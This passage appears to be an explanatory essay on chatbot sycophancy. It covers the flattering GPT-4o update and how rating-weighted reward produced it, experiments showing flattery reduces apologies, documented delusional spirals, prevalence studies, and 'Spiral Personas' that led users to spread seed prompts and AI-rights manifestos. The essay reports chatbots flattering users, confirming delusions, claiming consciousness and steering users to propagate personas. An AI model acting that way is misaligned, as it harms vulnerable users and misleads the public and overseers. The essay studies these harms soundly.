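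One reported change in belief extends beyond the chatbot. After a month, people who had talked to relationship-seeking models were 4.93 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect. This is relevant to Harari's worry about AI systems swaying the debate over their own rights, because people who think AI can suffer may be less willing to let a regulator shut an AI system down.

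Most participants still thought AI was not conscious, and nobody measured whether the change affected any political choice. It is also unclear whether the bond caused the change. The warm models talked about their feelings and experiences, and some people may have taken this as evidence of consciousness.

The reliance score has a similar limit. It combines people's reports of having used the model's information or acted on its advice with their wish to talk to it about problems. That suggests a little more influence on daily life, but the score does not record what the advice was or whether anyone would have acted differently without it.

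The model also agreed more as it became warmer. When Kirk and colleagues tested it on a standard measure of sycophancy, its score rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trials used a slightly narrower range of doses. Some of what looks like attachment to a friendly chatbot may therefore be a preference for one that agrees with the user.

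## Does flattery change what people believe?

Flattery from a chatbot makes people more certain they are right, and in rare cases it has helped sustain delusions. There is much less evidence that it leads people to views they were not already inclined to hold.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

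The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's signals cover, among other things, whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

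Giving user ratings more weight in training can tip a model into flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody intended it. OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had a similar effect because together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

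Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experienced staff chat with the model, and tries it on a small number of users. The automated tests looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. The users seemed to like the model, but this was hardly independent evidence because the trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped cause the problem. Some staff said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

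By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew there was a problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Nobody at the company had meant to make the model flatter users, and nothing suggests that the model had any plan either. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so an accident like this could affect many people before anyone noticed.

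OpenAI's later models flatter less than GPT-4o did. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and had several models write the next reply to each. GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic 35.5% of the time and GPT-5.4's about 21%, roughly the same as the older GPT-4 Turbo's. Delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, fell from 50.3% of GPT-4o's replies to 15.6% of GPT-5.4's.

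Other companies' models did not improve as clearly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was sycophantic in 37.6% of replies, and one version of Grok 4.20 produced delusional content in about 70%. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. Companies have also released newer models since.

Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Flattery therefore seems most common where users have the fewest facts to check it against.

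### Feeling right and saying sorry

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattery affects ordinary people. They first gave 11 models 11,587 questions and statements about things people had done or planned to do. The models affirmed these actions 49% more often than humans did.

That figure seems to mean percentage points, because it matches the average across three sets of material. The models affirmed users 48 points more often than people did on general requests for advice. They sided with the poster on 51% of Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

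The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had found them at fault, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a flattering or a critical model.

After the live chats, people who had talked to the flattering model felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale (25%). They were also less willing to apologise, make the first move or change their behaviour, by about half a point (10%). The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

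Participants also rated the flattering AI's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. A developer that trains on users' ratings therefore has an ongoing incentive to let flattery return.

Neither a warm, human-like tone nor being told that the advice came from a human made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. But flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, and participants often described the flattering model as fair or honest. They seem to have mistaken agreement for impartial judgment, which has more to do with trust than with attachment.

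The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones, not neutral ones, so some of the difference may come from critical replies persuading people to apologize. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The main outcomes were intentions that people reported right after one exchange, and nobody checked whether they later made up with the other person.

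### Two delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a chatbot's agreement and a user's false belief strengthen each other over a long conversation. The New York Times described two well-documented cases in 2025.

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, began using ChatGPT in 2024 for spreadsheets and legal advice, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), a reprint of the first article. He thought of it as a search engine that knew more than any human could, and did not know that it tended to flatter. In May 2025 he asked it about the theory that we live in a simulation. ChatGPT told him that the world had been built to contain him but had failed, and added, "You're waking up" (quoted in Longreads, 2025). Torres later said that the chatbot had distorted his sense of reality and almost killed him.

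Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his eight-year-old son had asked him to watch a video about it. He came to believe that he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of the second article, puts the conversation at 300 hours over 21 days.

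Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time it assured him that it was. Checking was sensible, but he was asking the chatbot that had misled him. He finally realized it wasn't real with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2025).

Neither man had a relevant history of mental illness, according to the newspaper. Torres had used ChatGPT for practical work for months, so the trust he had built up in it may have mattered as much as its flattery. Both spirals happened in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update, so that update can't be the whole explanation.

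### How common are such cases?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, and the estimate doesn't separate them from people whose condition the chatbot had worsened.

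In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to look for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. In about one in 2,100 (0.048%), there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. The second figure is probably too low, since people don't always tell a chatbot what they did next.

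Flattering validation was the most common way these conversations distorted reality, and outright fabrication was rare. For example, Claude agreed with users that they were under surveillance or had a divine calling. Typically, the user asked for validation, received it, and built a more elaborate belief on it.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up from users more often than average. Such conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues are unsure why. One possibility is that different people were submitting feedback.

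Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Both factors were more strongly associated with actual harm than the user's vulnerability or dependence was. These are only correlations, and someone with a delusion may become attached to Claude because it endorses that delusion.

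Clinical records give a much smaller number. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 people (0.013%) whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They note that this is close to OpenAI's figures, but the resemblance means little because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users or messages. The search could also find only cases where a clinician had asked or heard about chatbot use and recorded it.

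### Do chatbots cause delusions?

The blogger John Gruber (2025) objected that the New York Times article about Torres had plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed his delusions, but none that it caused them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, is more cautious and concludes that the case reports can't even establish that chatbots make psychosis worse.

The Vanderbilt records mostly support Gruber. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. In six others, the AI had become the subject of the delusion. Seventeen patients were having their first psychotic episode, but 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. It therefore seems more likely that people are especially susceptible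 early in a psychotic illness than that chatbots were making healthy people ill.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs caused his mania, but chatbot responses like these may make such an illness harder to treat, which can do serious harm.

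*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas. Every user expressed friendship or love for the chatbot. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was conscious. Conversations tended to continue much longer after either side expressed romantic interest.

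These users volunteered, many of them through a support group, because they had come to harm. The researchers did not compare them with people who chat just as much and stay well, so we can't tell from the logs whether the flattery caused the delusions.

The replay test in *DelusionEval* removes part of this difficulty, because every model answered the same messages from the same users. The models' replies differed greatly, so the response a troubled user gets depends partly on the chatbot. Adding 100 earlier messages to the conversation also raised the share of replies with delusional content by about four percentage points. The test can't measure whether the users would have recovered sooner with a better model, and nobody could ethically assign vulnerable people to a flattering one to find out.

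*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerabilities combine with a model's sycophancy and its tendency to state falsehoods as fact. This fits the evidence better than blaming only the user or only the model. Chatbots probably worsen delusions much more often than they start them, although cases like Brooks's suggest that previously healthy people are also at some risk.

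### Does flattery only follow the user?

The main objection to treating flattery as a route to power is that the user determines which beliefs it reinforces. ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to think he was a great mathematician and Torres to think he was escaping a simulation. Neither belief served a goal that OpenAI or an ambitious AI would plausibly have chosen. In the Claude conversations, too, users mostly brought the belief and asked Claude to confirm it.

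Flattery can still push many people in the same direction. In the *Science* experiments, it made people less willing on average to apologise, whatever their quarrel was about, but that change doesn't make a population easier for an AI to govern.

A stranger pattern on Reddit fits the objection less well. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), Adele Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand. She found many users who said they had "awakened" a character in their chatbot, nearly always in ChatGPT and probably in GPT-4o. She calls these characters Spiral Personas because they constantly write about spirals, recursion and consciousness.

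According to Lopez, a typical user reported such an awakening in April 2025. In May the user introduced the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto the persona had written. Over the summer the user and persona took up a project together. Some pairs spread "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, or "spores", files that preserve a particular persona. Others founded online communities or campaigned for AI rights. By July the chatbot was writing almost everything that some of these accounts posted.

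Lopez doubts that the flattering update of late April, which many people blamed, was the main cause, because the number of cases had already jumped at the start of that month. She suspects an earlier update, on 27 March. Users attributed some of the effect to ChatGPT's ability to remember past chats, but it gained that ability on 10 April, which is also slightly too late to explain the jump.

Lopez found that chatbot users with different interests converged on the same obsession, and that most had not seemed the type to start such a project. Some were upset to discover that others had published "their" insights, which suggests that they had not knowingly copied them. If the chatbots had only followed their users, the obsessions should have differed. These findings are the best evidence so far that a flattering model can steer users as well as follow them.

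The evidence is not conclusive. In the few full transcripts Lopez found, the user had often begun with someone else's seed prompt, so some of the similarity must come from people copying one another. She was also looking for accounts that fitted the pattern, and can't say what share of users they represent. A few personas opposed the spiral ideas, apparently because their users did. She adds that campaigning for AI rights usually matched a value the user already held.

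A commenter on the essay raised a different objection, that readers cannot tell from a posted text what the person posting it believes. Someone who thinks a conscious being is in distress might spread its messages out of misguided kindness, and we don't need a parasite to explain that. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build churches, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Lopez replied that she had not wanted to psychoanalyse strangers. She thinks most of them took the ideas at least somewhat seriously, and that the chatbot had also inflated their sense of self-importance.

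The commenter is right that Lopez can't establish motives from Reddit posts. But users who sincerely believe that ChatGPT is conscious may have got that belief from a chatbot, since chatbots often encourage it. In 18 of the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot presented itself as having feelings or being conscious. If users campaigned for AI rights because of such claims, the chatbot influenced their behaviour, whether or not we call them victims.

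Lopez suspects that the personas spread much as a parasite does, without intending anything, because personas that led their users to post seeds and manifestos produced more personas like themselves. She doesn't think a plot is the most likely explanation, but she doesn't rule one out. The phenomenon subsided in August 2025, when OpenAI temporarily removed GPT-4o. Some manifestos were explicitly meant to enter the training data of later models, a way of spreading that no longer depends on any user remaining devoted.
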